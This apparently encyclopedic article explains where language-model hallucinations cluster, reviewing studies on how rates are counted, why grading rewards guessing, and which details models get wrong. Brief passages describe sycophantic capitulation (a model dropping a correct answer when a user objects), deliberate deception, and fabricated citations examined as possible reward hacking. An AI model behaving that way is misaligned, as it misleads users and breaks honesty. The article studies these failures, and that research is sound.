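# Where language model hallucinations concentrate: specific details, sparse topics, forced completeness and pushback

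## What a hallucination is and how its rate is counted

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its source. Some authors call this confabulation. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write false statements as fluently as true ones, so tone gives a reader little help in telling them apart. The errors are unevenly spread. A model may explain correctly how vaccines work and then give the wrong year for a particular trial, or invent the paper that reported it. Some of these errors come from missing knowledge, and others come from the way a model complies with a request.

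### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. After the words "The treaty came into force in", most of the likely tokens are years. If the training text mentioned the treaty often, a single year gets nearly all the probability. If it hardly mentioned the treaty, the probability spreads over many years, and the software still picks one. The sentence is equally well formed in both cases. This procedure does not look the fact up, although many products now add a web search and place the results in the model's input text.

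The probabilities come from two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that really came next more probable. What the model can later recall about treaties is stored in those parameters, since it keeps no copy of the corpus. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and rewarding the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The model learns at this stage to follow instructions, keep to a format and respond to objections. It may also learn abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the information is missing. The model generates an abstention like any other text, so "I don't know" has to be more probable than a guess.

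### Hallucination and its neighbours

Contradicting a supplied document is the error most often confused with hallucination from memory. For example, a user pastes in a contract with a notice period of 30 days, and the model's summary gives 60. A gap in the model's knowledge cannot explain this error, because the right answer was in the contract. In a reasoning slip, the facts are right but the inference is wrong, as when a model correctly gives a painter's dates as 1843 and 1907 and then says that she died at 54. In deliberate deception, the model has the true answer and gives a false one in order to mislead. Deception can be hard to identify from outside. A model that abandons a correct answer when a user objects also had the true answer available one message earlier, but there is no need to assume that it aimed to mislead.

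*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the user's input can neither support nor refute it. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, as in the case of the contract. The paper distinguishes both from factuality, which is correctness measured against the world. If a model's training text stops in 2023 and a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics were held, the answer "Tokyo" is out of date but faithful to the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. A popular myth that the model picked up from thousands of web pages is not one either.

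Bang and colleagues define hallucination strictly because it and other factual errors have different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is uncertain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while giving it fresh documents improves factuality. The strict definition is awkward to apply because developers seldom publish their training text, so Bang and colleagues draw questions from Wikipedia, assuming that nearly every advanced model has trained on it. Most other tests count a false answer as a hallucination whatever the training data contained, and the wider definition at the start of this section does the same.

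A fabrication is a hallucination whose object does not exist, such as an invented paper, quotation or product code. *HalluLens* tests a closely related failure by asking models about things that do not exist, including an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" and a printer from an imaginary brand, and counting how often they describe them anyway. Among 13 models, most of them released in 2024, the rate ranged from 7% for the largest Llama 3.1 model to 86% for a small model from Mistral, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 42%. The only accurate reply was to say that the thing was unknown, because there was no fact to recall.

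### What the rate is a share of

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and it declines 15. Its hallucination rate is 25% if the denominator is all the questions, 29% (25 out of 85) if it is only the questions the model attempted, and 62.5% (25 out of 40) if it is only those the model did not answer correctly.

All three figures are legitimate, but they have different uses. An organisation can use false answers as a share of all questions to estimate how many its staff will meet. Someone reading an answer needs false answers as a share of attempted questions, because the model has already answered. False answers as a share of questions not answered correctly measure how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back when it lacks the right one.

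The choice can reverse a comparison. In the Wikipedia test of short questions, Bang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was wrong on 48% of the questions it attempted, and GPT-4o on 45%. These rates are similar, but the Llama model refused 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. The table's other percentages for the two models are calculated from these figures.

| | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
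|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 25% | 29% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 45% | 91% |

Judged by the last column, GPT-4o is about ten times worse than the Llama model. But it answered 53% of the questions correctly, against 9% for the Llama model, and most users would consider that difference more important.

The rate in the last column can also stay the same when a model gives fewer wrong answers. If the model in the example learns the answers to 24 of the 40 questions it had missed, 15 that it used to get wrong and 9 that it used to decline, it will have 84 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 6 abstentions. Its wrong answers will have fallen from 25 to 10, but the rate will still be 62.5%, because the total of wrong answers and abstentions will have fallen by the same proportion, from 40 to 16.

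### Claims and responses

For long answers, one can report either the share of individual claims that are false or the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. The second number is usually much larger. If 2% of claims are false and each response makes 20 claims, about a third of responses will contain an error, provided that errors occur independently. If the errors cluster in a few responses, the share is lower.

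*HalluLens* counts by claim in its test of long answers. It measures precision, the share of a response's claims that the reference text supports, and GPT-4o reached 71%. However, a model can raise its precision by surrounding one doubtful date with a dozen safe generalities. Counting by response suits legal work better, because one invented citation is a serious problem for a court even if the brief's other 99 are real. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal drafting test that Artificial Analysis lists among its other evaluations on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination.

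### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis is an independent company that tests AI models, and AA-Omniscience is its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each question calls for a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number, and is meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. The model gets no documents or search tool. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

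Another model then grades every answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while a reply that the model is not certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of answers in these four grades, the definitions are:

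- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is therefore calculated the same way as the 62.5% in the example. A partially correct answer counts in the denominator but not the numerator, so a model that rounds when it is unsure of the last digit lowers its rate. The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues point out a flaw in this score, which is that a model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested.

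The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had already published and added new ones. It warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the original version, so the two sets of results can't be used to show a trend from 2025 to 2026.

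The figures for autumn 2026 differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both ran at maximum effort, the setting that allows a model the most reasoning before it answers. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, listed the rise from 4% to 11% as one of the new model's drawbacks. But Artificial Analysis' current results page gives Carbon a rate of only 4% at medium effort, so a rate is incomplete without its effort setting.

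GPT-6.2 Astra still had the second-highest accuracy in the same November results, behind Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable general model. Fable is first on the current page, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The difference between those two numbers is the share of wrong answers, about 12% of all questions. Only 21% of questions lacked a fully correct answer, so Fable's hallucination rate is roughly 57%, which is not low. A user who asked it all these questions would get a wrong answer to about one in eight, while the 57% covers only the questions it didn't answer fully correctly.

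A model can also get a low rate in the opposite way, by answering almost nothing. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's current page, at 8%, and an earlier version of the page ranked another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1%. In a milder case from the original 2025 results, GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions and Haiku to about a fifth. How much a model knows and how readily it guesses are separate properties, and post-training strongly affects how readily it guesses, because most grading gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

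The questions are deliberately hard, exact and specialised, which makes errors more likely, so a rate of 59% does not mean that anything near 59% of what a model tells its users is false. Because the questions are both exact and specialised, the test also cannot separate the effect of exactness from that of obscurity. Each question is asked on its own, with an explicit invitation to abstain, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when a user demands a full list or argues back.

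### Four places where errors gather

Errors concentrate in four situations, each given here with an invented example.

- Exact details such as dates, numbers, names, quotations and citations go wrong more often than the general account around them. A model describes correctly why a town built its bridge and then says that it opened on 14 May 1931, when the true date was in 1934.
- Topics with little training text draw more false statements than well-documented ones. Asked who founded a small weaving cooperative in the Andes, a model supplies a name, a birthplace and a career for a person who never existed.
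- A request for a set number of items, or a form with fields to fill, can lead a model to add entries that do not belong. A user wants ten novels set in lighthouses, the model can recall six, and the list has ten.
- An objection from the user can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user replies that this doesn't sound right, and the model apologises and names Sydney.

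## Why training produces guesses instead of admissions of ignorance

A model that doesn't know a date can decline to give one, but it often gives one anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training text is true. It argues that post-training then leaves many of them in place because the tests developers use to judge models give more credit for a guess than for an abstention. The paper supports the claim about pretraining with theorems about base models, which have been through pretraining only. The claim about post-training concerns incentives, and the evidence for it is less direct.

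### From judging text to writing it

The theorems rest on a comparison between writing valid text and recognising it. All the plausible texts a model might produce fall into two sets, the valid texts *V* and the errors *E*. "I don't know" belongs to *V*. The model's error rate, *err*, is the probability that it generates a text in *E*.

Now give the model a classification test. Half the items are valid texts from the training data, half are errors picked at random from *E*, and the task is to say which are which. A language model can take this test as it stands, because it already assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Let *m* be the share of items that this rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any base model trained on error-free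 text:

*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

|*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of valid texts to errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. For one person's birthday it is 2/364, since only the right date and "I don't know" are valid. The last term, *δ*, measures a departure from the training data, namely the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training data.

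The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. If the model gives an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|, that error adds more than 1/|*E*| to *err*. The same error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so this mistake adds at least twice as much to *err* as to *m*. The model can also give valid texts too little probability. Suppose the valid texts below the threshold make up 30% of the training data, and therefore 15% of the test. A model that matches its training data must put about 30% of its probability below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of that 30%, because each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so nearly all of it goes to errors.

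Pretraining keeps *δ* small. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would improve its predictions, so training would make that adjustment. A model can avoid the bound only by departing from the training data. For example, if a tenth of the training text reads "I don't know" and a model writes nothing else, it never makes an error, but it puts all its probability on a text that should get a tenth. Its *δ* is then 0.9, and the bound no longer guarantees a minimum error rate.

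The bound is high only where valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so base models seldom misspell. Counting letters is harder for a model that reads tokens. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1. A better model removed the error without needing any more facts.

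### Facts with no pattern

Birthdays are different, because you can't infer the date from anything else about a person. For facts like these, the bound is simpler and depends on singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20%, and a calibrated base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

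The share of singletons indicates how much the sample is missing. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, if a fifth of the statements in a sample are singletons, about a fifth of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday is not in the sample. A model that matches the source writes about such people at the same rate, but it has no information about their birthdays, so it picks the right day about once in 365 times. The singletons themselves are not necessarily among its errors, since it may well have memorised them.

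The exact theorem makes some deductions. With *N* training statements, it guarantees with 99% probability that:

*err* ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

For 100 million statements, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a minimum of about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. For 1 million statements, the minimum is about 8%. The 20% figure therefore applies to very large collections of facts. The minimum cannot be much higher than the singleton rate, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about that rate.

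When every fact appears many times in the training text, the bound does not imply any errors. The names of national capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Invented references are harder to explain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that publications tend to appear in many places, which should keep their singleton rate low, yet models often invent them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

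"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a small test from May 2025 that asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the day and month only if it knew them. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the model had no particular date stored and was drawing from a spread of possible ones, as the theory predicts. But DeepSeek-V3 was a finished assistant with explicit permission not to answer, so the theorems about base models cannot by themselves explain its answers.

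### Training on facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by building training sets with a known share of singletons, which they call monofacts. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new records. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. That is below the monofact rate, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also rose.

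Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small neural language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, a birth date, a home town, a college, a subject, a job title and an employer. They varied the monofact rate from 15.5% to 99.8% by repeating some biographies more than others. Models trained on sets with fewer monofacts hallucinated less and learned faster.

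More surprisingly, Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by deliberately duplicating training examples. With the monofact rate at about 28%, they trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%, although the model had learned no new facts. Repetition made it overconfident about the repeated examples, so it generated more from those and less from the rest, where it was uncertain. Its accuracy when prompted for a particular fact stayed roughly the same, while a model trained without the duplication kept improving slowly. In the bigram models, the benefit vanished when they duplicated every example, because this left the relative frequencies unchanged.

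The timing of the duplication had opposite effects in the two model families. Late duplication raised hallucination in both GPT-2 models, and early duplication lowered it by 8% to 10%. Today's assistants resemble GPT-2 more than T5, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how duplication would affect them. The experiments still support the theory's main claims that hallucination rises with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data and that a less calibrated model can hallucinate less.

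### Calibration after post-training

One objection is that the bound subtracts *δ*, which pretraining keeps small but post-training need not. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated and that its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that uses rewards. When *δ* is large, the theorem no longer guarantees that the model will make errors.

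Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In the Nature version, they go further and argue that aligned models, meaning those that behave as intended after post-training, should be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

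In the theorem, calibration means that the model's output matches its training text, whereas users care whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday departs a long way from ordinary text, but it may still judge its own knowledge perfectly. The reply answers the objection, but it also means that the singleton rate gives no definite prediction of how often a finished assistant will be wrong, and the argument depends on grading for that.

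### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns no marks.

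A review of ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench, in which models repair software, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, found that nine gave no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open-ended ones. On a four-choice question, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining even when the model has no relevant information. On an open-ended question, guessing scores better only if the model has at least some information.

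The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The figures below follow from the formula.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
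|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is 80% sure of its answer should give it if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and abstain if the penalty is 9. The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues want each question to include the penalty, because the right amount of caution depends on the use, and a model can adjust to the penalty only if it has been told.

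All of this describes the best policy for a test-taker, but it does not establish that training pushes models towards that policy. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does, because developers consider benchmark scores when they choose data, methods and finished models. But leading models differ widely in how readily they guess, even though every developer faces the same leaderboards, so developers can resist whatever pressure the benchmarks exert.

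### Tests of changed grading

The Nature version includes experiments in which the prompt contains the grading rule. They use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one comparison, two small OpenAI models answered first with no rule stated, and then after being told that only correct answers earn credit, so they should guess if unsure.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
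| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When no rule was stated, an accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When a single added instruction told GPT-5-mini to guess, its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56. Only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

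In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also became less accurate. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer watching accuracy alone would reject the method. When the scoring included a stated penalty of 1 for each error, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too.

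Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the double-checking, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. Incentives in the prompt cannot fully correct a model that overestimates its chances of being right.

These experiments changed the instructions but not the training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause because it added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that rewards can control guessing, but weaker evidence that benchmark grading made commercial models guess.

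Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that training had rewarded existing open-weight models for appearing well sourced. Across 900 questions, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Such a reward would explain the rise, but Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that had simply learned to follow instructions could produce the same results by supplying citations whenever users request them.

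### Reasoning training and abstention

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the part of post-training that most resembles right-or-wrong grading. For example, the model attempts a math problem, a program checks the final answer, and the model is rewarded only if that answer is correct. If the incentive account is right, this training should make models less likely to abstain.

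Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that it does. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some assume something false, and some lack necessary information. For the last kind, they deleted everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. They scored each model by the share of such questions on which it abstained, counting a request for clarification or a statement of uncertainty as an abstention.

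Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average in a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which the reasoning models had trained. The models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of problems and got worse on another.

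The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If the doubt is already present in a model's working, ignorance can't fully explain why it guesses.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked abstention across the post-training stages of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage. Training on sample conversations and on human preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reduced it. This supports a narrower version of the incentive account, in which the harm comes from rewards that give no credit for "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues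 suggest the reward as the cause only as a hypothesis, and their models date from 2025 or earlier. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in a newer comparison of seven reasoning models and traced it to their reasoning training.

### Errors on facts the model has stored

Both halves of the argument assume that the model is uncertain because it lacks a fact. But models also make mistakes about facts they can produce at other times. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B-chat on the same facts in several wordings. They always took the model's most probable next token, so chance could not explain differences between the answers. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics.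 When asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field?", it answered that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

Jiang and colleagues then read off which word the model favoured at each internal layer. On their measure, the correct word came first in 78% of cases when the final answer was right but in only 31% when it was wrong, so in most failures the model never retrieved the fact. These failures were only weakly linked to the subject's popularity. However, the researchers count errors broadly. In a sample of about 200, roughly half named a wrong entity. Nearly a fifth expressed uncertainty, like the reply about Barrow, and these abstentions are failures of recall but not hallucinations.

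Larger and newer models sometimes answer wrongly even when they give the correct answer substantial probability. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities of the tokens that could begin a model's answer. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Its opening tokens, such as "Saint", "St" and "C", had about 50% of the probability between them, but none had more than 24%. The model instead chose "Mos", the opening of a wrong answer, which had 31%. Across nine post-trained models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers occurred when an opening of the correct answer had at least 20% of the probability, and this share rose with model size.

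The headline range overstates how often the model had the answer. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model began with a correct token and then continued incorrectly, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model favoured Smith. The stricter cases, in which the model began with a wrong token despite giving the right one substantial probability, made up 3% to 10% of all errors.

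Yeom and colleagues found firmer evidence about training by comparing post-trained models with base models. In these stricter cases, the probability on the wrong token rose with size among the post-trained Qwen models, from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest, while in base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Post-training had made the larger models more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones. Departing from calibration could in theory free a model from the singleton bound, but in these cases it made the model's errors more confident.

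Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the most advanced models had stored nearly all the facts in their test, and that many errors came from failing to retrieve them. Letting a model reason before answering recovered a substantial fraction of the facts it had otherwise failed to retrieve. Reasoning can therefore help when the model has stored the fact, although it can do harm when the question has no answer, as it did in AbstentionBench.

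## Dates, numbers, names and codes

A specific detail fills a place in a sentence where many values are plausible, only one is right, and the surrounding text does little to show which. The year in "The bridge opened in 1934" is an example. The word "in" is not, because grammar leaves almost no alternative. Some names also fall outside the definition, such as "Palace" after "Buckingham", which is close to certain. When a sentence needs one exact value, the model writes a wrong one both when it lacks the fact and when it fails to retrieve it, so the two failures look the same.

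### Right type, wrong value

A model learns from every sentence with a year after "opened in" that a year belongs there, but it can learn when a particular bridge opened only from sentences about that bridge. As with birthdays, it can therefore predict the type of detail with near certainty while having almost no information about the correct value.

Context usually narrows the range of plausible answers without determining the correct one. If the passage mentions steel cables and the Great Depression, the model will favour years around 1930 and avoid 1731. Its guess falls close to the truth, so a reader is less likely to notice the mistake.

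Long numbers and codes are also easier to get wrong, because a model writes them in pieces and one wrong piece makes the whole thing wrong. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each digit of a seven-digit code right, independently of the others, it would get the whole code right only 48% of the time.

Errors also concentrate in exact details partly because vaguer statements are harder to prove false. If a model dates a 1934 event to 1931, a grader can mark the answer wrong, but would have to accept "between the wars".

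### Word by word in biographies

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset built from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The researchers divided the text into 18,785 units, averaging 1.6 words each, and labelled each unit as hallucinated or not. They started from an earlier dataset that had split the same biographies into single statements and marked each one true or false. GPT-4o transferred those labels to the units, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. For example, one sentence gives a man's date of birth correctly but wrongly gives his birthplace as Ramos Mejia, so only the place is labelled as hallucinated.

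Of the units, 15% were hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues then tagged each word's part of speech and calculated how often words of each kind fell inside a hallucinated unit. The rate was 36.2% for numbers, 30.9% for proper nouns and 11.7% for adpositions (words such as "in" and "of").

In this dataset, content words were wrong about three times as often as words that only connect them, but there is less support for the idea that numbers and names are special. Numbers were only slightly worse than other content words. Common nouns had an error rate of 33.6%, higher than proper nouns, and adjectives had a rate of 28.9%. A biography can be wrong about someone's profession, such as "lawyer", as well as their surname.

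Errors were also more common towards the ends of sentences. The error rate was 9% in the first six words, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. This is probably partly because English sentences tend to open with a subject the reader already knows and put new information later. The biographies come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced, so the pattern is more useful than the rates.

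### Type by type in answers

Direct questions allow a cleaner comparison because the researcher chooses what kind of detail the model must supply. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Dates, quantities, places, and relations to people or organisations each made up a quarter of the facts. They turned each fact into a question, such as when Albert Einstein was born, and gave the models no documents to consult.

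On English facts, GPT-4o incorrectly answered 34.2% of questions about dates, 31.7% about people and organisations, 16.5% about quantities and 12.8% about places. It declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions of any type. The sample also covered three groups of languages, so each rate is based on about 170 questions at most. The difference between dates and people could easily be due to chance, but the difference between dates and quantities is too large for that. The four rates average 23.8%, while the paper reports 22.4% for English overall, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

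Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by kind:

- 34% confused related people or things, for example because their names were similar.
- 28% gave the wrong date, such as a date of death in place of a date of birth.
- 24% gave a wrong number in the right units.
- 14% gave a value with no clear source.

Most of these wrong answers were of the right type, and many were true of something related. A model that gives a person's date of death as their date of birth has learned something about the right person but mislabeled it, which is closer to a retrieval failure than to a blind guess.

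GPT-4o's error rate rose from 22.4% for the best-covered group of languages to 35.7% for the middle group and 44.1% for the least covered. The error rate of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rose from 27.8% to 39.2% and then 48.3%. Shen and colleagues built the questions from English labels, so these results are weak evidence about how well either model handles the languages. The subjects probably became more obscure from one group to the next.

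### Whether numbers are the worst

Numbers are the worst category in HalluEntity, whereas quantities are third worst of four in FactNet. These results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the numbers in a biography are days and years. HalluEntity's rate for numbers is therefore largely a rate for dates, which are also the worst category in FactNet. FactNet's quantities are measurements, such as heights and areas. Models may do better on places because context helps more. For example, a footballer's nationality and first club narrow down a birthplace but not a birthday.

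Studies also disagree about how often models get names wrong, because some prompts supply the name and others don't. Person names had the lowest hallucination rate of any kind of named entity in HalluEntity, at 13.4%. Yeh and colleagues think this is because each prompt named the person ChatGPT was to write about. When Shen and colleagues asked models to supply a person or organisation themselves, GPT-4o's error rate was more than twice as high. A name that the model can copy from the prompt is not a detail in the sense defined above, and counting it as one makes the error rate for names misleadingly low.

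*C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order with Chinese questions drawn from online encyclopedias. GPT-4o was wrong on 35.7% of questions about times and places and 31.8% of those about named entities, but only 13.0% of those about attributes, such as what an object is made of or used for. Most of the other 15 models also did badly on the first two types. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to faulty memory and partly to the questions, since a question about a date or name has only one right answer. The test puts times and places in one category, so it cannot confirm that places are easier.

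In real conversations, models seem to hallucinate most often about numbers and dates. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, studied 400 conversations that members of the public had with 25 models in 2023. Annotators checked two exchanges in each and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 replies. The topics with the highest rates were mathematics and number problems, and dates, time and calendar information, both at 60%. The rate was 36% for medical questions and 32% for geography.

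However, Ren and colleagues counted any incorrect reply as a hallucination, and they link the two highest rates to weak reasoning about numbers and time. In one example, the model garbled its equations for an algebra problem about the price of a bat and a ball, a reasoning error that storing more facts would not have prevented. The individual rates are also rough, because the 24 topics averaged only about 17 conversations each. Nearly half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model far weaker than those in common use today.

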